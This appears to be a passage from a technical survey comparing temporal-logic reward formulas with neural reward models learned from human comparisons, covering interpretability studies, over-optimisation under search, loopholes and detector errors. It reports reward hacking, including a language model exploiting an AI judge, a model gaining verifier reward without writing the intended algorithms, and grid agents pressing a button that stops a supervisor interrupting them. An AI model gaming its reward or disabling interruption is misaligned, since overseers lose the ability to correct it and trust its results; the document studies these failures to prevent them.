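The most common mistake people made when reading formulas was about "until". "P until Q" requires Q to happen eventually, but about half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought P could go on forever. The same mistake is easy to make with the pedestrian rule from Karagulle and colleagues' driving study, which requires a car to stay behind the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone. If the pedestrian is still there when the recording ends, a car that waited the whole time has broken the rule under the usual definition of "until", and its robustness is negative.

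Practice might reduce these misreadings. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that sets questions around them and explains each mistake. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. In 29% of the errors, people assumed an "always" that wasn't there. The paper doesn't measure whether people improve as they use the site.

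### Finding faults in a formula

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested the harder skill. They recruited 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). In a capture-the-flag game on a grid, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL formula that constrained blue's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

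On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points between participants. Half of the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer too, so they were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

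The format of the formula made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Some questions showed the raw formula, some an English translation with one condition per line, and some a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). However, participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so when they were wrong, which is dangerous in a safety reviewer.

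Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

In a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people better at the task. They asked 55 people to judge ten formulas each in a similar game. One group only read the formulas. Another drew example trajectories before answering, and a third also got automatic feedback on whether each drawing satisfied the formula. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%.

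| | Reading only | Drawing examples | Drawing with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Time taken | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. After exclusions each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. But drawing took people about twice as long, and even a ten-point gain would leave more than a quarter of the judgements wrong.

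When participants got no feedback, 34% of the trajectories they drew didn't satisfy the formula, although the instructions required it. Drawing good examples could also mislead people about bad formulas, because participants had to draw three winning trajectories to call a formula valid, and these are no evidence that the formula excludes losing ones. One participant checked formulas in a better way, by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and seeing whether the formula would stop it.

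Both experiments used an abstract game and mostly novices. An engineer who knows the system and wrote most of the formula should do better, but perhaps not by much, because Siu and colleagues say most mobile robots would need more complex formulas than theirs.

### Judging trajectories instead of formulas

People may not need to read the formula if they can judge well-chosen examples of what it allows. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool based on this idea. The tool starts with several candidate formulas and finds examples that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool drops candidates that conflict with the user's answers too often.

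They tested it on three LTL problems, using correct and incorrect formulas that trained people had written in two earlier studies. Fifty crowdworkers ended up with the correct formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150), without needing to know LTL or seeing any formulas. In the earlier studies, the trained people had written a correct formula for the same problems in 43% and 44% of cases. The comparison is fairly rough, because it wasn't randomised and the trained people had to write their formulas from scratch. Most of the crowdworkers' lead also came from one of the three problems.

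Prasad and colleagues have better evidence from experiments with other formal languages, in which they assigned people to different conditions. On one pattern-matching problem, 22% of participants who read a list of candidate expressions chose the right one, compared with 72% of those who judged examples without seeing the list. For a policy on access to financial documents, the figures were 40% and 70%. On the other five problems, the gains from judging examples ranged from 8 to 40 percentage points, and three of those gains were not significant. Showing the candidates alongside the examples made no significant difference.

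Finding a good example is a job for a program. To separate two formulas $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, it searches for a trajectory that satisfies

$$(\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2) \vee (\neg\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2).$$

Car B would distinguish the street rule from the faulty version without "always". In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) choose examples that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so each answer removes about half of the list. Narrowing a thousand candidates to one then takes about ten answers, whereas comparing candidates two at a time could take 999.

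This works when the right formula is on the list. It is less clear how well examples can identify a formula without a list. Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) study when a finite set of labelled examples can distinguish one LTL formula from all others.

### What a learned weight means

None of these experiments included weights, which in a weighted formula are the part that comes from the comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues argue that the weights show which clauses and moments matter. It is tempting to conclude that the clause with the largest weight matters most, but this can be exactly backwards. Take two clauses joined by "and":

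| Margins | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | min(2, 3) = 2, from clause 1 | min(8, 3) = 3, from clause 2 |
| −2 and −3 | min(−2, −3) = −3, from clause 2 | min(−8, −3) = −8, from clause 1 |

When "and" joins two clauses, the score is the smaller of their weighted margins. Raising the weight on clause 1 therefore makes clause 2 determine the score if the trajectory satisfies both clauses, and makes clause 1 determine it if the trajectory violates both. With "or" the pattern reverses, because the score is the larger weighted margin. For example, margins of 2 and 3 with weights of 4 and 1 give a score of 8, from clause 1. So a reader has to know the operator and the sign of the margins to interpret the size of a weight. The normalised weights that Mehdipour and colleagues proposed avoid the reversal.

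Weights also depend on units. If an engineer records speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour, every speed margin shrinks by a factor of 3.6, and the weight on that clause has to grow by the same factor to keep the scores the same. So a weight of 3.6 beside a weight of 1 may reflect only the choice of units.

A further problem is that very different weights can fit the same comparisons. Suppose trajectory P has margins of 2 and 3, trajectory Q has margins of 4 and 1, and a person prefers P. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the scores are

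$$r(P) = \min(2w_1, 3w_2), \qquad r(Q) = \min(4w_1, w_2),$$

and P comes out ahead whenever $w_1$ is more than half of $w_2$. Weights of 0.6 and 1 satisfy this (P scores 1.2 and Q scores 1), and so do weights of 1 and 0.01 (0.03 and 0.01). With one pair of weights, clause 1 decides P's score, and with the other, clause 2 does. The person's answer gives no reason to favour either story about what they care about. More comparisons would narrow the range, but in the robot navigation experiment Karagulle and colleagues fitted more than 64 weights to five comparisons.

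A designer could measure this uncertainty. The MILP that fits the weights could also find the smallest and largest ratios between two weights that still satisfy the same number of comparisons. If the ratio can be anything from 0.5 to 1,000, there is no point in interpreting it.

A single score can be explained more reliably. Minima and maxima each pick out one value, so every score is the margin of one predicate at one step, multiplied by the weights above it in the formula. Car C's score of 0.4 is its margin of 2 km/h at step 2, times 0.2. An engineer can tell exactly which reading produced the score and how a small change in that reading would affect it. A neural reward model's score has no such simple explanation, because it usually combines every step and every input.

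### Reading a neural reward model

Some neural reward models are readable too. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained a decision tree in the same way as a network, by gradient descent on Bradley–Terry comparisons. A test in an ordinary tree sends each state left or right. In a differentiable tree it sends the state left with a probability, which changes smoothly with the test's parameters:

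$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $x$ is the state, $w$ and $b$ are learned, $\beta$ sets how sharp the test is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward is an average over the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. For a more readable version, one can use only the most probable leaf.

Their clearest example is CartPole, a simulation in which a cart slides along a track and has to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole leans by at most 12 degrees and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. A program used this reward to compare trajectories. These came from random actions, so the pole nearly always fell long before the cart got near the 2.4-unit limit. The tree had only three tests, and a plot of each showed that they depended mostly on the pole's angle. None captured the limit on the cart's position.

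Kalra and Brown could see this before training any policy. They then trained policies to confirm it, with 200 as the best possible return:

| Average return | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The network had learned nearly the same mistake, but Kalra and Brown found it only by training a policy and starting the cart somewhere unusual. Both models seemed fine in the standard test.

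They found similar faults in the trees for two Atari games. In Breakout, the tree gave reward for bricks already missing instead of for hitting bricks. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward to frames with the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy, probably because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the trees or on a neural network moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive there without firing.

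In these games, policies trained with the best tree scored lower than those trained with the neural network. The mean of the middle half of the results was 29 for the tree and 49 for the network in Breakout, and 95 and 255 in Beam Rider. Those trees used the average over all leaves, the version that is harder to trace. Even a tree with only 15 tests, trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 9 apart, was difficult to interpret. Kalra and Brown read the trees themselves and knew the true reward, so these results don't show that someone who didn't know it would have noticed the missing limit.

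A temporal formula for CartPole would probably contain the limit on position because its designer would write it in, and the limit would then apply whatever the data looked like. But if the designer forgot the limit, the comparisons would not help recover it, and a reader would have to notice that it was missing, as with the tree.

The usual tools for inspecting ordinary networks are less direct. Kalra and Brown list saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect the reward, and counterfactuals, which change an input to see how the reward responds. They avoided heatmaps for the Atari games because earlier results had been mixed. The colour swap by Hwang and colleagues was in effect a counterfactual test, and it exposed reward models that had learned to follow colour instead of size. Such tests can be decisive, but only if someone already suspects colour. A cruder check that works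 without a prior suspicion is to sort a large set of recorded states by predicted reward and look at both ends of the list. Kalra and Brown did this for each test in their Atari trees. They also suggest training a tree to imitate an existing network and reading the tree, although the tree might leave out the quirk that matters.

### Checking by machine

A formula has an exact meaning, so a program can check it even if no person understands it. In model checking, a program takes a model of the system and a formula, and either proves that every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula or returns one that doesn't. This can establish that a car obeys the rule, but not that the rule is the right one. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out.

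A solver can also help check the requirements if a person tells it what to look for. If someone asked it for a trajectory that satisfies the printed stop-sign rule and comes to rest beyond the stop line, it would quickly return one in which the car stops in the middle of the intersection and stays there. But someone has to think of this possibility first, and that person could change the rule to exclude it.

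Alternatively, the program can propose trajectories and a person can react to them. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a varied set that satisfies the formula by the smallest margin, since these are likely to include the odd cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations from a safety standard into STL. It describes a similar tool, STL Debugger, which generates examples from a formula so that its writer can compare them with what they meant. The researchers, who have a background in logic, found it useful for their own formulas, but this is a report from users rather than an experimental result.

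The same approach could cover learned weights. Once the weights are fixed, a MILP solver can search for two lawful trajectories in which one brakes more gently at every step but gets the lower score. Given a speed limit at each step and a model of the car, the solver could have found a pair like D and E before anyone drove on the new street. This would catch the bad weight more reliably than depending on a reader to question the 0.2.

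Solvers can also search for such pairs in small neural networks, because many common networks are built from linear pieces. The search needs a lot of computation for larger networks, and the solver has to prove properties that a formula has by construction, such as that no speeding car outscores a lawful one. A formula is therefore still easier to check, but more because of what a solver can prove about it than because a person can read it. The best-supported way for a person to check either a formula or a neural reward model is to judge trajectories.

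## Is a formula harder to exploit than a neural reward model?

People checking a reward model rarely judge the trajectories that a planner or trained agent ends up producing. An optimiser looks for the highest score, and a trajectory can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Networks and formulas both overrate some behaviour. A network's errors come from training and tend to be largest far from the training data. A formula scores every trajectory exactly as defined, so its errors come from differences between the definition and what people want, or from mistakes in the measurements it uses.

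### How search magnifies errors

A plan's learned score is its true score plus an error. Suppose the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A plan whose learned score is 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in true score, and error accounts for the other 2. Search still finds better plans, but the improvement is half as large as the learned scores indicate. Search does harm when the errors grow faster than the true differences, as they can when it reaches behaviour that nobody compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a good fit to the training data does not guarantee accuracy on the different behaviour that an optimised policy produces. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that in language models the true reward first rises and then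 falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, work out how much error a planner can tolerate. Their planner samples $N$ plans at each step and gives more weight to those that score highly. Let $w_i$ be the weight on plan $i$ relative to an equal share, so that $w_i = 1$ for every plan means no search at all. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{apparent gain} \;-\; \sigma_e \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2},$$

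where the gains are relative to the average plan and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans makes the square root about 16. If the learned scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 256 is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above average. The inequality then guarantees a true gain only if the errors vary less than 0.18 times as much as the scores. Spreading the weight evenly over the best 64 plans lowers the apparent gain to 1.3 standard deviations but the square root to 1.7, so the planner can tolerate errors four times as large.

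This worst-case bound holds for any score. For a formula, the error is whatever people care about that the formula leaves out.

### Accurate rewards, useless policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of how networks fitted to comparisons fail under optimisation. In its three simulated tasks, a robot has to move the tip of its arm to a target (Reacher), bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), or scratch a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons per task, and the resulting networks ordered 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly.

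The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards:

| | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
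| Itch Scratching | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the policy's training. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the joints' angles and speeds, and high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. Spinning took the arm to speeds that the training data barely covered, where this weak correlation produced a large predicted reward. In Feeding, nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

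Removing the irrelevant inputs drastically improved performance in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needs. Missing inputs also hurt performance. When the reward model in Feeding had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

In Itch Scratching, Tien and colleagues tried using more data, a larger network and error-free comparisons, and removing irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added a hand-made input called "scratched", which, much like a predicate in a formula, recorded whether the robot had performed the scratching motion.

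### Harder search, worse results

Bakshi and Bose measured the same effect in planners. They trained small Bradley–Terry networks on comparisons and used a planner to search for high-scoring plans near the behaviour of a policy that imitated the training data. The planner used the true simulator, so it couldn't exploit errors in a model of the robot. The table shows the true return for a simulated two-legged runner and for two robot-arm tasks.

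| Reward model | Gentler search | Harder search |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, 2,000 crowdworkers' comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Runner, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Open a drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer, 2,000 simulated comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Slide a plate, 500 simulated comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Slide a plate, 2,000 simulated comparisons | 977 | 319 |

More preference comparisons made search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. On a one-legged robot, harder search lowered the score even when it used the true reward (from 575 to 396), because the robot often toppled after the 20-step planning horizon ended. The reward model therefore did not cause all of the losses on that robot.

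The most striking failure involved a network trained on human judgements. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer trajectories without knowing their true returns and, excluding ties, agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of them. With a network trained on these answers, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but stronger search failed to open it in all 20. The imitation policy that the planner started from had opened it in all 10 of its runs.

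Reward models that judge video have similar weaknesses. *CriticHack* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which one such model gave credit to robots that handled the wrong object, and these errors then affected policy training.

### What defences achieve

One defence is to keep the optimiser close to the behaviour in the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training distribution, but the agent exploited the penalty too and did worse. Bakshi and Bose had more success with a planner that limits its search according to the estimated size of the reward model's errors. They estimated the errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the planner then kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. The method restricts search even where it would help, and it can't detect a bias that the reward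 model shares with the person ranking the pairs. Comparing the planner's own trajectories and adding them to the training data helped most, which supports the training loop that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

Researchers working on language models have tried to remove the shortcuts themselves. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains reward models to ignore features such as length and an agreeable tone, and reports that policies trained on them depend less on these shortcuts. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from a few non-negative factors and also report less over-optimisation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* argues that correcting for a bias the designer anticipates leaves other weaknesses exploitable.

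*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge instead of a network fitted to comparisons. When a language model was trained to convince the judge that its mathematical solutions were right, its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and largely prevented the decline. Without a word limit, however, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning by writing at length.

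### Leaving a requirement out of the formula

Li and colleagues proposed temporal logic rewards in 2016 partly to address reward hacking, because a formal language lets designers state complex requirements precisely. This works for exploits that the designer foresees. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents in a small grid where the built-in reward favours pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting them. Agents trained on that reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs, while agents rewarded for satisfying "eventually reach the goal, and never press the button" never pressed it.

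A requirement has no such effect if nobody writes it down. The pedestrian rule in the driving study by Karagulle and colleagues requires a car to stay behind the crosswalk and below a speed limit until the pedestrian has gone. It doesn't require the car to go anywhere. Suppose the limit is 10 m/s and three cars start 20 metres before the crosswalk. A pedestrian steps out two seconds later, crosses and leaves.

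| Car | What determines the score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Drives up at 5 m/s, waits 2 metres before the crosswalk, then goes on | distance to the crosswalk while waiting | 2 |
| Never moves | margin below the speed limit | 10 |
| Races through at 25 m/s before the pedestrian steps out | distance beyond the crosswalk when the pedestrian appears | 30 |

The parked car scores higher than the considerate one, and learning different positive weights can't put the considerate car ahead. While the pedestrian is there, the parked car is at least as far from the crosswalk and at least as far below the speed limit at every step. A neural network could learn from a comparison in which someone rejects the parked car, but the driving study's data contained none.

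If the formula also required the car to "eventually pass the crosswalk", the parked car would violate it. The robot navigation formula that Karagulle and colleagues used for planning has similar goals and deadlines, so a robot that stays put violates it.

Exact checking doesn't prevent exploitation, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows for computer programs. A language model earned reward whenever a verifier proved that its program met a formal specification. Some specifications were too weak to define the task, and one included a helper function that already computed the answer. The model collected the reward without writing the intended algorithms, even though the verifier worked correctly. These specifications weren't temporal formulas, but an agent could exploit a weak temporal formula in the same way.

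Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, provide more ambiguous evidence. They trained agents on temporal logic rewards and scored them on a measure of task completion withheld from the agents. In a grid task called Conveyor Belt, agents with logic rewards averaged 27% to 29%, compared with 61% for agents with the built-in reward. In Sokoban, the averages were 52% to 53% with logic rewards and 50% with the built-in reward. These averages include episodes early in training, and the paper doesn't establish whether the Conveyor Belt agents had found a loophole or had learned badly.

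### Avoiding the condition

The third car in the table could speed without breaking the rule because it passed the crosswalk before anyone stepped out, so the rule's condition never held. Tests in the driving study's own scene wouldn't reveal this loophole, because the pedestrian there is already on the crosswalk as the car approaches.

Bacchiani tested how often trained agents satisfy a conditional clause in this empty way. In a version of the grid game FrozenLake, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever enters an "activation" square, visit a "reset" square afterwards. One route to the goal passes through both squares, and an equally short one avoids them. He checked a trajectory by treating the reset as impossible, which turns the clause into "never enter the activation square". If the trajectory still satisfied the formula, the clause was irrelevant to it.

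Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula made the reset clause irrelevant an average of 24 percentage points more often than comparable agents did. Agents that also received intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying the formula did so about 17 points less often. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, including agents whose reward ignored the formula, so the logic reward wasn't the cause.

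Avoiding a warning is often sensible, so these agents did nothing wrong. But we can't tell from their perfect satisfaction rates how they would act if the condition arose, and Bacchiani recommends tests that force it to arise. The experiments used small grids and handwritten formulas, with no learning from comparisons. His tests would also work on the racing car, which satisfies even the stricter rule "never be short of the crosswalk while a pedestrian is there".

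### Ignoring everything but the worst moment

Maximising robustness doesn't reward good behaviour at the moments that don't determine the score. When every weight is 1, the street rule (never exceed 30 km/h, and at some point slow down to 5 or less) gives a car a score of at most 5, because speed can't fall below zero. A car that stops gently once and never exceeds 25 km/h scores 5. A car whose speeds are 25, 0, 25, 0 and 25 also scores 5, so maximising robustness doesn't favour the gentler drive. A penalty on energy use or harsh braking would separate the two, but the designer has to anticipate the need for one.

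Averaging robustness over uncertain outcomes can also favour a policy that usually breaks the rule. Suppose one policy always satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1, while another reaches 10 in 40% of runs and −1 in the rest. The second policy scores higher, with an average of 3.4, although it breaks the rule in most runs. Soundness holds for each trajectory but does not extend to the average. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore maximises the probability of satisfying the formula instead.

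Their method outperformed agents trained on robustness, which had lower robustness as well as lower satisfaction rates. This suggests that those agents had trouble learning from a reward that depends on the whole trajectory, so the result doesn't show that they had exploited the average.

### Fooling the detectors

A predicate such as "a pedestrian is present" needs a detector, and an optimiser can search for situations where the detector is wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, using reward machines, which are small state machines that track progress through a task. Designers can translate many temporal formulas into reward machines.

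One of their examples is a robot that has to make sure the dishes are clean. From outside the kitchen, its detector gives a probability of 1/3 that they are. If the robot treats the estimate at each step as fresh evidence, its belief that the dishes were clean at some point after $t$ steps is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t,$$

which reaches 98% after ten steps, although the robot has done nothing. The correct probability is still 1/3, because the errors at different steps are the same error repeated. In a mining task, agents that updated their beliefs in this way usually ended up digging in the same square again and again, which raised their estimated chance of having found gold without producing any. An agent that took account of the repetition was much less sensitive to the detector's errors.

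The researchers also describe a car that can see a traffic light only when facing forwards. If the light is usually green and the car assumes it is green when it can't see it, the car has an incentive to reverse through the junction. The pedestrian rule has the same weakness. The car gets an infinite score when it misses a pedestrian, so a planner whose route affects what the camera sees could gain by approaching from behind a parked truck. A designer could prevent this by treating a hidden crosswalk as occupied.

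In a follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give agents the true reward during training, so detector errors can distort only the agent's view of its own progress. If a formula's reward came from the faulty detector, the agent would have a more direct incentive to exploit the detector's errors. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that methods for learning reward machines usually assume perfect detection, and offers one that doesn't.

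Stricter detectors can help. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to decide whether a robot has succeeded at a task, and found that the model's plain yes-or-no answers overstated success. In a check of 40 trajectories, counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced false positives. An optimiser can still search for the false positives that remain.

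### Are a formula's flaws easier to find?

The argument for formulas is that they have fewer flaws and that those flaws don't change. A formula for Reacher that used only the distance to the target couldn't reward spinning, because it would contain no joint speeds. Once a designer has excluded the parked car, no later change to the weights can make it acceptable again, whereas retraining a network to fix one error can create another. But nobody has counted the flaws, and a short formula permits many trajectories that its writer never imagined.

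An exact optimiser will exploit any flaw that gives a bad plan the highest score. If the parked car has the highest robustness among the available plans, a MILP solver that finishes its search will always return it or a plan that scores equally well. A weaker search can miss a flaw, as in the drawer experiment, where the same network was harmless under one setting and useless under another. A formula combined with an exact solver doesn't have this accidental protection.

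However, reliable exploitation is useful before deployment. The first simulated plan would show a car that doesn't move, and most people would see at once what was wrong, even if they couldn't have spotted the missing clause by reading the formula. This works only if someone looks at the plan and the simulation includes the right situation. A solver tested only with pedestrians already on the crosswalk would never produce the racing car, and one that assumes perfect detection would never produce the car that hides behind the truck.

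A formula is therefore harder to exploit where the exploit would break a written rule, provided that the detectors work. Where no written rule applies, the formula's only protection is its limited vocabulary. None of these studies optimised a formula and a neural reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so the size of the difference is unknown. Researchers could measure it with Bakshi and Bose's design by fitting both models to the same drivers' answers, planning with each under increasingly intensive search, and asking those drivers to compare the results. The test should also include a network with the rule added as a filter.

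## What happens when the true preference cannot be written in the formula?

A car has to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead and from a cyclist beside it. The formula joins the two requirements with "and". The car exceeds these minimums by $x$ and $y$ metres respectively. One passenger, who likes space but doesn't care where it is, prefers the drive with the larger $x + y$.

| Drive | $x$ | $y$ | Total |
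|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| b | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| c | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The passenger prefers both b and c to a. Weighted STL scores each drive as $\min(w_1 x,\, w_2 y)$, so a scores four times the smaller weight. If $w_1 \le w_2$, a scores $4w_1$ and c scores at most $w_1$. If $w_2 \le w_1$, a scores $4w_2$ and b scores at most $w_2$. Whatever the weights, a scores higher than at least one of the drives the passenger prefers to it.

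The fitting procedure still returns weights, because it maximises the number of satisfied comparisons, and here the maximum is one. Weights of 0.1 and 1 give scores of 0.9 to b, 0.4 to a and 0.1 to c. Swapping the weights ranks c highest and b lowest. The choice between these solutions is arbitrary because the data don't favour either. The passenger likes b and c equally, but the fitted formula scores one of them nine times as high as the other.

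The error extends beyond these three drives. With weights of 0.1 and 1, a drive with 8 metres to spare on both sides scores 0.8 and ranks below b, even though its total is 16 and b's is 10. More comparisons don't help. If the passenger prefers b to a in 60 comparisons and c to a in 40, the best weights satisfy only 60 of the 100, while a score of $x + y$ would satisfy them all.

A weighted sum has the opposite problem. Suppose another passenger cares only about the tightest gap and so prefers a to both b and c. The formula reproduces this preference with equal weights. A weighted sum $v_1 x + v_2 y$ can do so only if both coefficients are negative, and it would then favour a car with no space to spare. A neural network that takes both margins as inputs could learn either passenger's preferences, because it isn't restricted to a minimum or a sum.

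### Kinds of misspecification

The larger total is one of several preferences that a template with learned weights can't reproduce.

| The person | What the fitted formula does |
|---|---|
| prefers to break a hard rule, as with a rolling stop | ranks the lawful trajectory higher |
| cares about something that no predicate measures | ties the trajectories, or uses another margin as a stand-in |
| has a ranking that the weights can't produce | satisfies as many comparisons as it can |
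| cares about a total or an average | scores one moment, and may favour one side arbitrarily |
| wants something to happen as rarely as possible | scores the worst occurrence, however many there are |
| finds two trajectories incomparable, or prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | gives every trajectory a score, which implies a consistent order |

The rolling stop is the only case in which the designer wants the formula to contradict the person's preference. In the fitting procedure of Karagulle and colleagues, no weights can satisfy a comparison in which the person preferred a rolling stop to a full one, so it never adds to the count of satisfied comparisons and has no influence on the weights. Someone who likes rolling stops still gets weights fitted to their other answers. A Bradley–Terry fit of the same formula would be more sensitive to such a comparison, because it could reduce its loss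 by narrowing the gap between the scores of full and rolling stops, even if it then fit other comparisons worse.

A missing predicate can do more damage. The street rule from earlier sections mentions only speed. If two cars drive at identical speeds but one passes a cyclist at half a metre and the other leaves two metres, the formula scores them equally under any weights. Real trajectories usually differ in speed as well. If the cars that leave more room also tend to be slower at step 4, the fit can lower the weight on step 4 and predict the passenger's answers fairly well. The weights then appear to show that speed at step 4 matters, and the predictions fail when a slow car passes too close. A neural network that receives the cars' positions can learn about the cyclist directly, but one that receives only speeds has the same limitation as the formula.

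Counts fail for much the same reason as totals, because a single margin at a single moment decides the score. Suppose a record gives the hardest braking on each of ten city blocks, and the rule is that braking always stays below 5 m/s². A passenger would accept one braking of 4 to avoid braking at 3.9 on every block. The steady braking has a margin of 1.1 on each block, so it scores 1.1 times the smallest weight. If the only hard braking in a drive falls on the block with that weight, the margin there is 1, so the drive scores at most 1 times the same weight, which is lower. Whatever the weights are, a single hard braking on at least one block scores worse than ten slightly softer ones.

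Temporal logic can express some limits on counts. To allow at most two hard brakings, a designer can nest three "eventually" operators to describe three brakings one after another, and put "not" in front. This formula makes a third braking a violation, but it doesn't rank a recording with one braking above a recording with two. No LTL formula can express certain other conditions, such as "an even number of lane changes", for recordings of every length.

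### How many rankings can the weights produce?

Even when the predicates are right, the weights may not allow enough different orders. Karagulle and colleagues' 2026 paper on rankings illustrates this with the same two-clause template and four trajectories, whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Only the ratio $w_2/w_1$ affects the order. When it is very large, the first margin determines every score and the order is 1, 2, 3, 4. As the ratio decreases, each pair of trajectories swaps places exactly once, until the second margin determines every score and the order is 4, 3, 2, 1.

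Four trajectories make six pairs, so there can be at most six swaps and seven rankings, out of 24. The paper lists seven. With its exact numbers, however, two of the swaps happen at the same ratio, so only six strict rankings occur:

| $w_2/w_1$ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
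| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The error doesn't affect the argument. The restriction gets worse quickly as the number of trajectories grows. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, so this template can produce at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable on a set of trajectories if adjusting its weights can produce every possible ranking of that set. A formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest such set. The two-clause template has a rank-capacity of 2 because it can put two suitable trajectories in either order, but can produce at most four of the six possible rankings of three trajectories. Rank-capacity resembles the VC dimension, a standard machine learning measure of how many examples a classifier can label in every possible way.

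### Testing a template

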